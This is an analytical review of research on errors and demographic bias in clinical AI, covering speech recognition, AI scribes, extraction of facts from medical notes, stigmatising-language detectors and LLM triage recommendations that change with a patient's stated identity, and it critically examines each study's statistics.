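Short answers such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" can be among the hardest for speech recognition systems to transcribe, yet one of these sounds may be a patient's whole reply to a doctor's question about chest pain. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, another 2026 review, reports that Google and Amazon systems got such sounds wrong more than 90% of the time, usually by dropping or distorting them.

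### From a spoken remark to a note

AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded visits, turn a patient's account into clinical prose, much like the small models in the three-voices experiment. They can also invent or lose facts. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care in 2025. All six left something out, and none was consistently free of errors. *Beyond human ears*, also from 2025, cites studies that found invented content at rates of about 1% to 3%, though the studies defined it differently.

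Human scribes also make mistakes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a comparison across 710 emergency visits in which notes for adult patients drafted with Abridge's software were about as good as those written by human scribes.

Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tracked individual interpreter errors through to the finished notes. Medical students acted out five visits between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking doctor, with an interpreter who made 20 planned mistakes. Two commercial AI scribes then generated notes from the recordings.

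In one visit, the patient said in Spanish that they did not hear well and sometimes had ringing in the right ear. The interpreter passed on only the ringing. One scribe then wrote that the patient had ringing "with no other hearing problems". The note therefore ruled out a symptom the patient had reported, which gives the next doctor less reason to order a hearing test. The interpreter made the original mistake, but a speech recogniser that dropped the same words could lead a scribe to make the same error.

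The interpreter's mistakes in relaying the patient's words reached the notes far more often than mistakes in relaying the doctor's. One scribe repeated 8 of 10 mistakes with the patient's words and 3 of 10 with the doctor's, and the other repeated 10 of 10 and 2 of 10. The scribes sometimes got the correct information from the original Spanish. One recorded a child's wheezing even though the interpreter had left it out. Rabotin and colleagues saw only the finished notes, so they could not tell whether a scribe had failed to recognise the Spanish or had recognised it but used the interpreter's version.

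A correct note can also hide a dangerous misunderstanding. In another visit, the doctor advised taking Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both scribes wrote six, so anyone checking the notes couldn't tell that the patient had heard a different instruction.

### Missing results by patient group

Hospitals have adopted AI scribes faster than researchers have compared how well they work for different patient groups. *Beyond Time Saved*, a 2026 paper on evaluating scribes, reports that most published evaluations cover mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. Scribes have been only partly tested in visits that involve interpreters, several languages or family members.

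Zolnoori and colleagues measured the racial gap in general speech recognisers, not in the notes that scribes produce. A better recogniser, or a language model that corrects unlikely words from context, could reduce that gap before it reaches the note. But a language model that guesses wrongly could turn an obvious transcription error into a plausible sentence that no one questions. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* warns that scribes may produce less accurate records for some groups, but bases this on the earlier speech recognition results rather than on finished notes.

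A hospital could run a direct test fairly cheaply by having people with different accents and speech disorders act out the same scripted visits, then counting the missing and invented facts in each note. Because the medical facts would be identical, differences in illness could not explain a gap. The hospital would need several speakers from each group to separate the effect of an accent from one person's habits.

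## Facts missed in medical records, by race and gender

Programs that search finished notes for facts, such as a diagnosis or smoking history, can miss more of them for one group of patients than for another. *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies* (He, Moldenhauer and colleagues, 2025) tested one such program separately on notes about non-Hispanic White and non-Hispanic Black US veterans with lymphoid cancers, a family of blood cancers that includes lymphoma and multiple myeloma.

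### One set of rules, two groups of veterans

The program looks for five kinds of fact: main diagnosis, cancer stage, performance status (a score for how well a patient copes with daily life), substance use, and exposure to toxic substances during military service. It first matches the note against lists of words and spelling patterns, such as "etoh" for alcohol or "Agent Orange", a herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam.

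Further rules discard likely mistakes. The program ignores unticked boxes in templates, such as "[ ] Multiple Myeloma". It accepts a performance status only if a valid number follows. It accepts a stage only if the note names a lymphoid cancer nearby, because the note may also give a stage for kidney disease.

He and colleagues refined these rules on 287 notes. They chose rules after two language models did badly. One model, FLAN-T5, found only 263 of 1,347 mentions of a diagnosis and produced text that was not in the notes. Both models are old, and a current LLM would probably do far better.

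The test used 89 notes about White patients and 106 about Black patients. In the table, precision is the share of the program's matches that were correct:

| Fact | Recall, White patients | Recall, Black patients | Precision, White patients | Precision, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance status | 96% of 54 mentions | 96% of 73 | 96% | 85% |
| Cancer stage | 69% of 71 | 60% of 116 | 94% | 85% |
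| Main diagnosis | 93% of 277 | 85% of 485 | 70% | 60% |
| Substance use | 61% of 104 | 76% of 148 | 65% | 66% |
| Toxic exposure | 62% of 29 | 60% of 5 | 72% | 50% |

The program missed about twice the share of diagnosis mentions for Black patients as for White patients (15% against 7%), but it missed more substance use mentions for White patients (39% against 24%). Both recall gaps were statistically significant. The nine-point gap for stage was as large as the one for diagnosis, but it could be due to chance because the notes mentioned stage much less often.

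Even the statistically significant results are less certain than they look. The published test statistics match a calculation that treats every mention as independent, but the 485 diagnosis mentions came from only 106 notes.

A program can miss one mention of a cancer and still identify the patient from another. If a note mentions the cancer four times and the program has a 15% chance of missing each mention, it would miss all four in only about one note in 2,000 ($0.15^4 \approx 0.0005$), assuming the misses are independent. Real misses tend to cluster, so the true rate would be higher, but results by patient would still be more useful than results by mention.

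He and colleagues attribute many of the misses to a lack of documentation standards. Doctors describe drug use and toxic exposures in many ways, and no word list covers them all. The results for performance status support this explanation, since doctors record it on standard scales and the program found 96% of mentions in both groups. The team recommends templates. They also recommend changing how developers sample the notes they work from, because older White adults dominate the patient population. Clinicians who had seen few notes about Black patients might well write rules that miss some of these patients' diagnoses, but this would not explain why the same rules found more of these patients' substance use.

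Differences in cancer type could also contribute. Multiple myeloma is about twice as common in Black Americans as in White Americans, and one of the team's examples of a miss is the abbreviation "MM". If doctors abbreviate myeloma more often than other lymphoid cancers, the rules will miss more diagnoses in Black patients' notes. Comparing the two groups within each type of cancer would test this.

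### Facts that never reached the note

Recall for toxic exposures was almost the same in both groups, but the notes about White patients contained 29 mentions and those about Black patients only five. Recall covers only exposures recorded in the notes, so it leaves out a veteran whose doctor never asked about Agent Orange.

Veterans could miss out on money and care because of these omissions, since the 2022 PACT Act expanded benefits for people exposed to toxic substances. The two counts are only a rough guide, because the team added notes containing words such as "Agent Orange" to the test sets, and the White veterans may really have had more exposures. The Veterans Affairs system has since introduced routine screening for toxic exposure, which should make its records more complete.

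A program that reads notes can find a fact only if someone recorded it and the program then recognises it:

$$\text{share found} = \text{share recorded} \times \text{recall on recorded facts}$$

Suppose doctors record 40% of housing problems in one group and 20% in another, and a program recognises 90% of those they record. It will find 36% of the first group's problems and 18% of the second's. A test on labelled notes would show 90% recall for both groups and therefore no gap. More training data could raise the 90%, but even a perfect program would find only 20% of the second group's problems.

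### What patients reported in a survey

Measuring the first of these failures requires information from outside the notes. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*, used a confidential survey of 414 patients at the University of Florida's health system. Their program, SODA, uses clinical language models to find social needs in notes. In an earlier test on labelled notes, it had scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines recall and precision. This time, it searched a year of each patient's notes, and the team compared the results with the patient's own answers:

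| What patients reported | Number of patients | Share the program found | Other patients it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty affording basics | 177 | 16.4% | 12.2% |
| No college degree | 87 | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Less active than peers | 76 | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Weak social ties | 63 | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| Regular drinking | 60 | 55.0% | 46.9% |
| No reliable transport | 53 | 0% | 0% |
| Unstable housing | 22 | 0% | 0% |
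| Violence from a partner | 18 | 5.6% | 12.1% |
| Drug use | 15 | 0% | 11.0% |

For everything except drinking, the program found between 0% and 16.4% of what patients reported. It found a larger share of drinkers only because it flagged almost half of all patients for alcohol.

Specificity, the share of patients without a need whom the program correctly left unflagged, was above 85% for every need except alcohol. It was 100% for housing and transport, but only because the program flagged nobody for them. The flags for money problems were barely informative, since half of the 58 flagged patients had reported such problems, compared with 43% of all patients.

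To find out why the program missed so much, the team reviewed 60 misses, ten from each of six domains. In only four did the note clearly contain information that the program failed to extract. In 20, the retrieved note was too short to judge. Other charts contradicted the survey, such as one that listed "Drug use: No" for a patient who had reported using drugs. Some recorded something different, such as days of exercise per week, when the survey had asked how active patients were compared with their peers. The review relied on keyword searches and AI-assisted sorting, so it shows only roughly how common each cause was.

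The research survey is also a doubtful standard. The hospital's own questionnaire covered many of the same patients' needs, but the two sets of answers were almost unrelated. Of the patients who reported money problems in the research survey, 56.5% also reported them to the hospital, compared with 62.9% of those who reported none in the research survey. Even the number of patients without a college degree differed, at 87 in one survey and 269 in the other.

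Wang and colleagues suggest that patients disclose more in a confidential survey and that the questions differed. This could explain why the totals differ, but it does not explain well why one survey's answers barely predict the other's, especially on education. A mistake in matching the answers to patients could produce this pattern. Someone should rule that out before using the low recall figures to judge the program or the doctors' notes.

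The team found few differences by race, sex or age. Only two of the 27 comparisons (nine domains for each of three characteristics) were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. One of the two concerned physical activity, where the program correctly flagged only four patients, none of them Black.

The comparison could easily have missed a real gap. It measured overall agreement between the program and the survey, which depends mostly on the many patients without a need. The team had aimed for a sample that was half Black, but only about 94 of the final 414 patients (22.7%) were Black. Black patients were less likely to answer the survey, and those who did were less likely to have both hospital survey data and usable notes. The study therefore left out people with no notes to search, for whom a program like this would find nothing.

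AI scribes might reduce the number of unrecorded needs, for example by including a remark about rent that a busy doctor would leave out. Wang and colleagues consider this possible but say nobody yet knows how much it would help. A scribe cannot record a need the patient never mentions.

In other cases, the program misses information that is in the note. *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* (2026) tested Llama 3 on discharge summaries from an Australian hospital. The model's recall was 88% for patients under 52 and 54% for older patients. Many of its misses involved indirect wording or past drug use. Better examples or instructions could correct these errors, because the facts are in the text.

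### Opioid misuse and adjusted thresholds

A developer can sometimes close a gap in recall without retraining the program. An early example is *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (2021), which examined a program that searches hospital notes for signs of opioid misuse. The program missed 32% of cases among Black patients and 17% among White patients.

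Programs of this kind give each patient a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold for one group, or raising that group's scores, catches more of its true cases but usually adds false alarms. In the 2021 assessment, recalibrating the scores removed the gap in miss rates. Recalibration added no information about any patient, so it changed which errors the program made without improving its ability to separate true cases from the rest.

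The miss rates also depend on how researchers decide who misuses opioids. *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* compared the program with screening interviews, in which patients reported their own drug use. The program flagged 1,081 patients whose interviews were negative, but a review of their charts found that 533 probably misused opioids. If members of one group are more reluctant to admit drug use, the interviews will miss more of their cases, and the program's measured error rates for that group will be wrong.

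A later program had a smaller racial gap. *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm* (2022) reports similar miss rates and false positive rates for Black and White patients. But 29% of the Black patients it flagged did not have a substance problem, compared with 22% of the White patients it flagged. This can happen when the problem is less common in one group.

*Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, a September 2026 review, found that evidence on fairness is most developed for opioid use. It cites the 2021 audit and a 2024 method that reduced racial disparities, but reports that such evaluations remain uncommon.

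### Small gaps and small samples

Some studies have found only small differences between groups. Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, tested three programs that look for symptoms in the notes of patients with long COVID. One, BioMedICUS, uses rules and a medical dictionary, and the other two are small language models that the team fine-tuned. These are their recall percentages for symptoms that patients had:

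| Program | Men | Women | White patients | Black patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMedICUS | 82 | 80 | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 74 |
| Llama 2 13B | 69 | 67 | 70 | 67 | 64 |

The gap between men and women was only two or three points. Differences by race were larger, and all three programs did best for White patients and worst for Asian patients. Because the programs read the same notes, a few unusually difficult ones could have produced this shared pattern. The test set contained about 150 patients with known race, only about ten of them Asian, and Thakkar and colleagues did not test whether the gaps were statistically significant.

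*Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (2026) found an even smaller difference with a larger and newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, which extracted symptoms from the notes of people with an implanted nerve stimulator. Its precision was 95% for both men and women, with confidence intervals of about two to four points either side. Precision does not count missed symptoms, though, so this result alone cannot rule out a gap in recall. A much smaller model in the same study had an F1 score of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients, but the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory because some groups were tiny.

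*Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference by race, despite a large gap in F1 between White patients (0.63) and Black patients (1.00). A perfect score when the average was 0.68 suggests that there were very few Black patients. The only significant difference between demographic groups was by ethnicity, with an F1 of 0.82 for Hispanic patients and 0.64 for non-Hispanic patients.

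### Misgendering and other stigmatising language

A program can also extract false information from a note it reads correctly, if the note itself is wrong. If a doctor refers to a transgender woman as "he", a program that infers gender from pronouns will record the wrong gender.

Xue and colleagues measured how often this happens in their corpus of MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. About half of the notes concern gender-expansive patients, including transgender and non-binary people, whose gender identity or expression falls outside the usual categories of male and female. To find these patients, the team searched for terms such as "transgender" and "nonbinary", then checked that each term referred to the patient and not, for example, to a relative.

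They labelled a note as stigmatising if it contained at least one of four kinds of wording:

- language that questions a patient's credibility or presents them as difficult, such as "completely out of control";
- statements that a patient did not follow treatment, such as "medication non-compliance";
- negative descriptions of behaviour, such as "Pt agitated";
- misgendering, meaning words that contradict the gender identity stated in the same note.

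| Wording | Gender-expansive patients' notes | Other patients' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Any stigmatising language | 62.3% | 25.5% |
| Any, leaving out misgendering | 41.8% | 25.5% |
| Credibility or difficult behaviour | 23.2% | 12.4% |
| Not following treatment | 27.9% | 12.4% |
| Negative descriptions, leaving out misgendering | 27.9% | 14.2% |
| Misgendering | 41.5% | not assessed |

Excluding misgendering makes the comparison fairer, because the team looked for it only in the gender-expansive group. After adjustment for race, age and language, the odds of stigmatising language in that group's notes were still 2.1 times as high.

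Patients aged 18 to 29 accounted for 46% of the gender-expansive notes but 11% of the others. Xue and colleagues report a check on 307 notes from each group, balanced by age, race and language, but their own age counts imply that a balanced sample could include at most 180 notes per group. Age still does not appear to explain the result, because stigmatising language other than misgendering was 10 to 16 percentage points more common in the gender-expansive group within each of the four age bands.

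Differences in illness might explain more, because doctors are more likely to write "agitated" or "non-compliance" about patients in a psychiatric crisis, and the analysis did not adjust for psychiatric illness or drug use. The search also found only patients whose gender identity a doctor had mentioned, which may have favoured notes where it was a prominent issue. But the team could not recognise misgendering in notes that used the wrong gender throughout, so the 41.5% figure for misgendering may be too low for the notes they examined.

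### Wording by race and ethnicity

The largest of these studies of wording, *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025), ran a language model over 206,248 notes about 18,646 patients at two hospitals in the northeastern United States. It found stigmatising language in the notes of 54.9% of Black patients, 49.7% of Hispanic patients, 46.7% of White patients and 45.4% of Asian or Pacific Islander patients. After adjustment for age, marital status, insurance and language, the odds of having such notes were 22% higher for Black patients than for White patients. Adjusting for details of the birth as well reduced the difference to 16%.

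The definition of stigmatising language was broad enough to include remarks such as "Unsure if patient telling the truth", but also "Complained of itching on palms/soles" and an instruction never to sleep in bed with the baby. Many doctors and nurses would consider the last two routine. Hulchafo and colleagues acknowledge that readers may disagree about which phrases stigmatise a patient.

Black patients were also more likely to have positive language in their notes, such as a statement of the patient's preferences, possibly because staff wrote more about them. A patient counted if one phrase appeared anywhere in the notes, so patients with longer records would be more likely to count for both kinds of language. The difference in stigmatising language persisted among both shorter and longer hospital stays, but length of stay is only a rough guide to the amount of text. The hospitals' records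 lacked race or ethnicity for 45% of patients, so the team estimated it from names and addresses.

Hispanic patients had 10% lower odds of positive language than White patients, although this difference was no longer significant after adjustment for details of the birth. In *Examining Linguistic Differences in Electronic Health Records for Diverse Patients With Diabetes*, Bilotta, Tonidandel and colleagues (2024) counted words from standard emotion lists in 12,905 diabetes care notes and found a similar pattern. The notes contained fewer positive adjectives for Hispanic patients and more negative adjectives for Black patients than for White patients.

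General-purpose lists of emotion words work poorly on medical text. The list of "fear and disgust" words, which were also more common in Black patients' notes, includes "abnormal", "adverse" and "distress", all of which doctors use to describe illness. The analysis adjusted for patients' age but not for how ill they were, so some of the difference could be because the Black patients were sicker.

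### Detectors that make more errors for one group

Hospitals could use software to flag stigmatising language for review, but the software may itself work less well for some patients. Xue and colleagues trained several detectors on their corpus and tested them on 151 notes, of which 72 were about gender-expansive patients. Their best detector was based on Longformer, a model designed for long documents. With misgendering included, it compared with a detector based on the older BERT as follows:

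| Detector and group | Stigmatising notes found | Other notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer, gender-expansive patients | 78% | 26% |
| Longformer, other patients | 85% | 10% |
| BERT, gender-expansive patients | 82% | 52% |
| BERT, other patients | 65% | 8% |

BERT wrongly flagged about half of the acceptable notes about gender-expansive patients as stigmatising. It may have learned to treat words such as "transgender" as a sign of stigma, because most of the training notes containing them were stigmatising. Developers who looked only at recall would have concluded that BERT worked better for this group.

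When misgendering was excluded, the Longformer detector found about 80% of stigmatising notes in both groups, and its false positive rates differed by only about three percentage points. Recognising misgendering is harder because the detector has to compare a pronoun with a statement of identity that may be pages away.

As in the opioid assessment, the team then set a separate threshold for each group. With misgendering included, this reduced the Longformer detector's gap in false positives from 15.8 points to 6.7 and nearly eliminated the gap in recall, while overall accuracy barely changed. However, only 27 of the gender-expansive patients' test notes were free of stigmatising language, so a single false alarm changes that group's false-positive rate by almost four points.

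Separate thresholds also require the software to know which group each patient belongs to. Hospital records often give a transgender patient's sex assigned at birth and omit their gender identity, so the software could apply the wrong threshold to the patients that separate thresholds were meant to help. Detection errors can also distort research on wording. Hulchafo and colleagues report their model's accuracy for each kind of language but not for each racial group. If the model raised more false alarms in Black patients' notes, some of the difference they found would come from the model rather than from the doctors and nurses who wrote the notes.

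## Recommendations that change with a patient's stated identity

An identity-swap test changes only a label in each case, such as "Black" or "transgender". The best-known one in medicine appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Researchers gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

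Even when the medical facts stayed the same, models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for patients with low incomes.

### Two baselines

The study compared these answers with the same model's answers to the same cases without a label, which shows whether the label had an effect. It also compared them with physicians' judgement of what each case required, which shows whether the effect made the answers better or worse. Suppose a model calls 80% of cases urgent without a label and 85% of the same cases urgent when the patient is labelled as Black. If physicians consider 90% urgent, the labelled patients get the better answers.

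The same result can also look large or small depending on the baseline. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. But suppose physicians see a need for an assessment in 10% of cases, and a model recommends one for 40% of unlabelled patients and 65% of labelled ones. The labelled rate is then 6.5 times the physicians' rate but 1.6 times the unlabelled rate.

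### How large the changes were

An earlier version of the study, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, gives more detail. It covered 500 cases and 23 labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the cases, and two physicians checked 200 of them. Nine other models then answered four questions about each version:

- whether the patient was urgent;
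- which tests the patient needed, from none to CT or MRI;
- where to treat the patient, from home to intensive care;
- whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

The table shows how far the average label moved a model's answers from its answers to the unlabelled cases, as a percentage of each question's scale:

| Decision | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.7 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2.3 (GPT-4o) |
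| Tests | 0.3 (Gemma 2 9B) | 1.2 (Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B) |
| Place of treatment | 1.0 (Gemma 2 27B) | 2.4 (Phi-3.5 mini) |
| Mental health assessment | 2.2 (Gemma 2 9B) | 25.0 (Qwen 2 72B) |

These averages ignore the direction of each change, so random variation alone would make them greater than zero. The team ran each version only once. If two identical runs disagree 8.7% of the time, the rate that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured in one model, the expected difference across 500 yes-or-no answers is

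$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times \sqrt{\frac{0.087}{500}} \approx 1 \text{ percentage point,}$$

even if the label has no effect. Most of the figures for urgency are therefore hard to distinguish from chance in any single model. The largest figures for mental health are far too big for this explanation.

Pooled together, the nine models rated Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients as urgent 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often than unlabelled patients. Mental health assessments increased by 2.5 to 32 points across gay or lesbian, bisexual, transgender and unhoused patients. Income had a modest effect on testing. In Qwen 2 72B, where this effect was among the largest, a high income raised the average answer by about a fifth of a step on the four-step scale.

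### A patient with back pain

In one case, a 45-year-old has lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment when the case described the patient as gay or lesbian, bisexual, non-binary or transgender, but not when it had no label. Two physicians who reviewed the case found no reason for an assessment.

The same thing happened when the label was "heterosexual". This label changed the models' answers in four of the five examples that Omar and colleagues published. Part of the effect may therefore come from mentioning sexual orientation at all. Emergency notes about back pain rarely mention it, and a model may treat the detail as relevant because it is unusual.

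Comparing a gay patient with a heterosexual one would separate the effect of an unusual detail from the effect of belonging to a minority. The team reports that models still recommended assessments about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual ones, so the unusual detail cannot be the only cause.

The team also challenged GPT-4o on 40 cases in which it had recommended an assessment only for the labelled version. In 30 of them the model cited the patient's identity, for example by saying that unhoused people are more vulnerable to mental illness. It withdrew 20 of those 30 recommendations, and 4 of the other 10.

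UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o cases, which matches the 20 out of 30. Across all 40 cases the rate was 60%. These reductions are weak evidence that the model recognised a mistake, because language models often change their answers when a user questions them. The team did not check how often GPT-4o would also have withdrawn a correct recommendation.

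### When a changed recommendation is an error

The simplest view is that every change in the recommendation is bias. The two versions of the case contain the same symptoms, test results and history, so the patients have the same medical needs and should get the same care.

However, a patient's identity can carry information about risk. Consultant360's *National Study Finds Significant Mental Health Disparities* reports that gender-diverse people assigned female at birth had odds of post-traumatic stress disorder 3.67 times those of cisgender heterosexual men. If 5% of those men had the disorder, about 16% of the gender-diverse group would have it. A doctor who ignored this difference would discard relevant evidence.

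A patient's circumstances can also justify a different recommendation. A patient with pneumonia who sleeps outdoors cannot rest in a warm room or easily return if the illness gets worse, so it could be good medicine to admit this patient and send home one who has housing.

The objection is strongest for recommendations about where to treat unhoused patients. It is weaker for mental health assessments, because a group's higher risk does not show that a member who has hurt their back lifting a box needs one that day. An unnecessary assessment takes time, may offend the patient and can distract from the physical problem. The objection hardly applies to scans. Poorer people tend to be in worse health, so if income carried information about the need for a scan, it would usually be a reason to scan the poorer patient.

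A physician baseline can show whether a change moves the answer closer to good care. But if the physicians see only the unlabelled case, they cannot take identity into account, and using their answer as the baseline means assuming that identity should make no difference. If they see the labels, their own prejudices can affect the baseline. One solution would be to have different physicians judge each labelled version and state the medical reason for any difference.

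Researchers can also choose cases in which identity should not affect care. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* used 19 such cases to test ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard in May 2023. In one, a chatbot suggested coronary artery disease for Black men, White men and White women, but not for Hispanic men, Black women or Hispanic women. Leaving out a heart diagnosis in such a case is much harder to defend than offering an extra assessment.

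### Conflicting results from later tests

Two tests of GPT-5 reached different conclusions. One of them, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), used 500 emergency cases with 32 patient identity labels and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups.

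That comparison may be misleading. In the 2024 version of the original study, GPT-4o's figures of 40.6% for transgender men and 73.3% for unhoused patients were increases over unlabelled patients. If the later paper's GPT-4o figures come from that version, it compares an increase with a rate. But recommending screening in every case, whatever the patient's complaint, is a poor result even without a comparison.

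*FairMedQA* (2025), by contrast, found GPT-5 the least biased of the models it tested. GPT-5's accuracy differed by 3 percentage points between demographic groups, compared with more than 19 points for the most biased model. *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* also found that changing a patient's gender or ethnicity had a negligible effect on accuracy, which stayed around 69% to 71%.

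These results can all be correct. Medical exam questions have one right answer, and a strong model can find it whatever the patient's identity label. Whether to offer a mental health assessment is a judgement call, so the label is more likely to affect the model's recommendation.

Another test found no significant effect of race or sex on the urgency of recommended care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) collected 960 answers from OpenAI's consumer health tool in January 2026 for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. In cases that clearly needed prompt care, the tool's recommendation was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients.

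The whole difference is three answers, the same as the difference in a single scenario about a dangerous complication of diabetes. The true gap could be anywhere from 8 points against White patients to 14 points against Black patients. The test did detect a larger effect unrelated to race, in which advice in borderline cases changed more often when relatives played down the symptoms. The test therefore makes a very large racial gap unlikely but cannot rule out one that matters. The study's supplement shows that the prompts stated race only for Black patients, so the "White" patients had no racial label.

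A study of dizziness found nearly the reverse of the original pattern. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 invented cases with 33 labels, running every combination ten times to average out much of the random variation. Models referred unhoused patients for mental health care 7.7 points less often than unlabelled patients, and Black transgender women 12.2 points less often. They recommended brain scans 4 points more often for patients with low incomes.

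A mental health referral for dizziness can imply that the symptom has a psychological cause. Fewer referrals could therefore reflect either a more thorough search for a physical cause or a failure to recommend useful help. Either way, if the direction of a bias depends on the complaint, a developer cannot correct it with one fixed adjustment per group. The differences were smaller when the case contained clearer diagnostic information, so more complete records might help.

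In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) studied models' explanations as well as their answers. They put descriptions such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before 150 exam questions and gave the questions to six models. The models' answers differed from those they gave without a description in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). GPT-4o mini compared the explanations and flagged stereotyped reasoning 3,128 times. Explanations may therefore become stereotyped even when the answer stays the same.

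Neither figure isolates the effect of race or sex. One altered question began with a 45-year-old White man who "presents with a 25-year-old woman" who had double vision. A model changed its answer, and GPT-4o mini flagged the new diagnosis, a tumour, as a possible stereotype about White men. The models also ran on a setting that lets answers vary between identical runs, and the team did not subtract that variation. No clinician checked the flags, 62% of which fell into a category called "other". Purkayastha and colleagues caution that a changed answer is not automatically unfair.

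None of the models named in these studies came out in the second half of 2026. The closest evidence on such recent models is Xia's test, in which the way patients expressed themselves hardly changed the leading models' diagnoses. That test did not state patients' race, sexuality or housing, so it cannot show whether the newest models still react to these labels.

### Stereotypes in invented patients

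Models can also introduce stereotypes when they generate a patient's identity. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 vignettes about US patients, covering 18 conditions, and compared the patients' race and gender with published statistics. If 60% of the invented HIV patients were Black, for instance, but only 40% of real ones were, the vignettes would overrepresent Black patients by 20 percentage points.

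For the typical condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high with o3-mini and 31 points too high with DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study by Zack and colleagues found an excess of 15 points with GPT-4. At least one racial group's share was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. Both models also overstated the share of whichever gender was more common among real patients.

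A model can produce such results even with accurate information about who gets a disease. If Black patients are the largest group with a condition, at 40%, a model that always writes the most typical patient will describe a Black patient in 100 cases out of 100. Each case is realistic, but together they overrepresent Black patients. In a sample of 20 reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1, the justification for its choices was that a disease was "more prevalent in" a group, with no figures given. Longer reasoning may therefore strengthen the tendency, though the GPT-4 results came from an earlier study with somewhat different prompts.

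The problem matters for developers who use synthetic cases to make up for missing records. If a medical school or developer asked a model for 100 lupus patients, students or software trained on those cases could learn to overlook the disease in groups underrepresented in the set. As a simple safeguard, a program could draw each patient's race and sex at random from real statistics before the model writes the case, much as RaDaR did with symptoms.

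### Whether scarce data is the cause

A model's output might change with a patient's identity label because its training text included too few patients from that group or described them in a biased way. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, tested whether ClinicalBERT had simply copied its associations from clinical notes. ClinicalBERT suits this test because researchers can read the MIMIC-III notes used to train it.

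Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted a description such as "Black female" and hid one word. ClinicalBERT predicts a hidden word by giving every possible word a probability. For some words, Soetan measured how the description changed this probability with the score

$$\log P(w \mid S, D) - \log P(w \mid S, \text{White male})$$

where $w$ is the hidden word, $S$ the sentence and $D$ the description. A negative score means that the model considers the word less likely for that group than for White men. For other words, Soetan compared the probabilities directly. The next step was to count how often each word appeared in real notes about patients of each race. The table compares these counts, per 10,000 words, with the model's predictions for Black women:

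| Word | White patients' notes | Black patients' notes | Prediction for Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 7.75 | 15.38 | Lower |
| Requested | 4.49 | 8.46 | Lower |
| Declined | 5.96 | 8.46 | Lower |
| Agitated | 4.38 | 4.62 | Lower |
| Presented | 41.91 | 50.77 | Higher |

The word "refused" was about twice as common in Black patients' notes as in White patients' notes, yet the model assigned it a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Of the 32 statistically significant associations in the audit, 21 (65.6%) ran in the opposite direction to those in the notes. Soetan concludes that the bias comes mostly from the model and that balancing the training data is unlikely to remove it.

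The evidence for this conclusion is weak. If the model's associations were unrelated to the notes, about half would contradict them by chance, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would occur about 11% of the time. The rate of contradiction was higher for Black patients, at 12 of 15, but these findings involve only a few words, often with separate results for men and women.

The word counts also appear to come from very little text. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000, the rate that one occurrence in 2,100 words would give. A single extra sentence could therefore reverse a comparison. The paper gives two sets of rates for "compliance", with the higher rate for Black patients in one and for White patients in the other.

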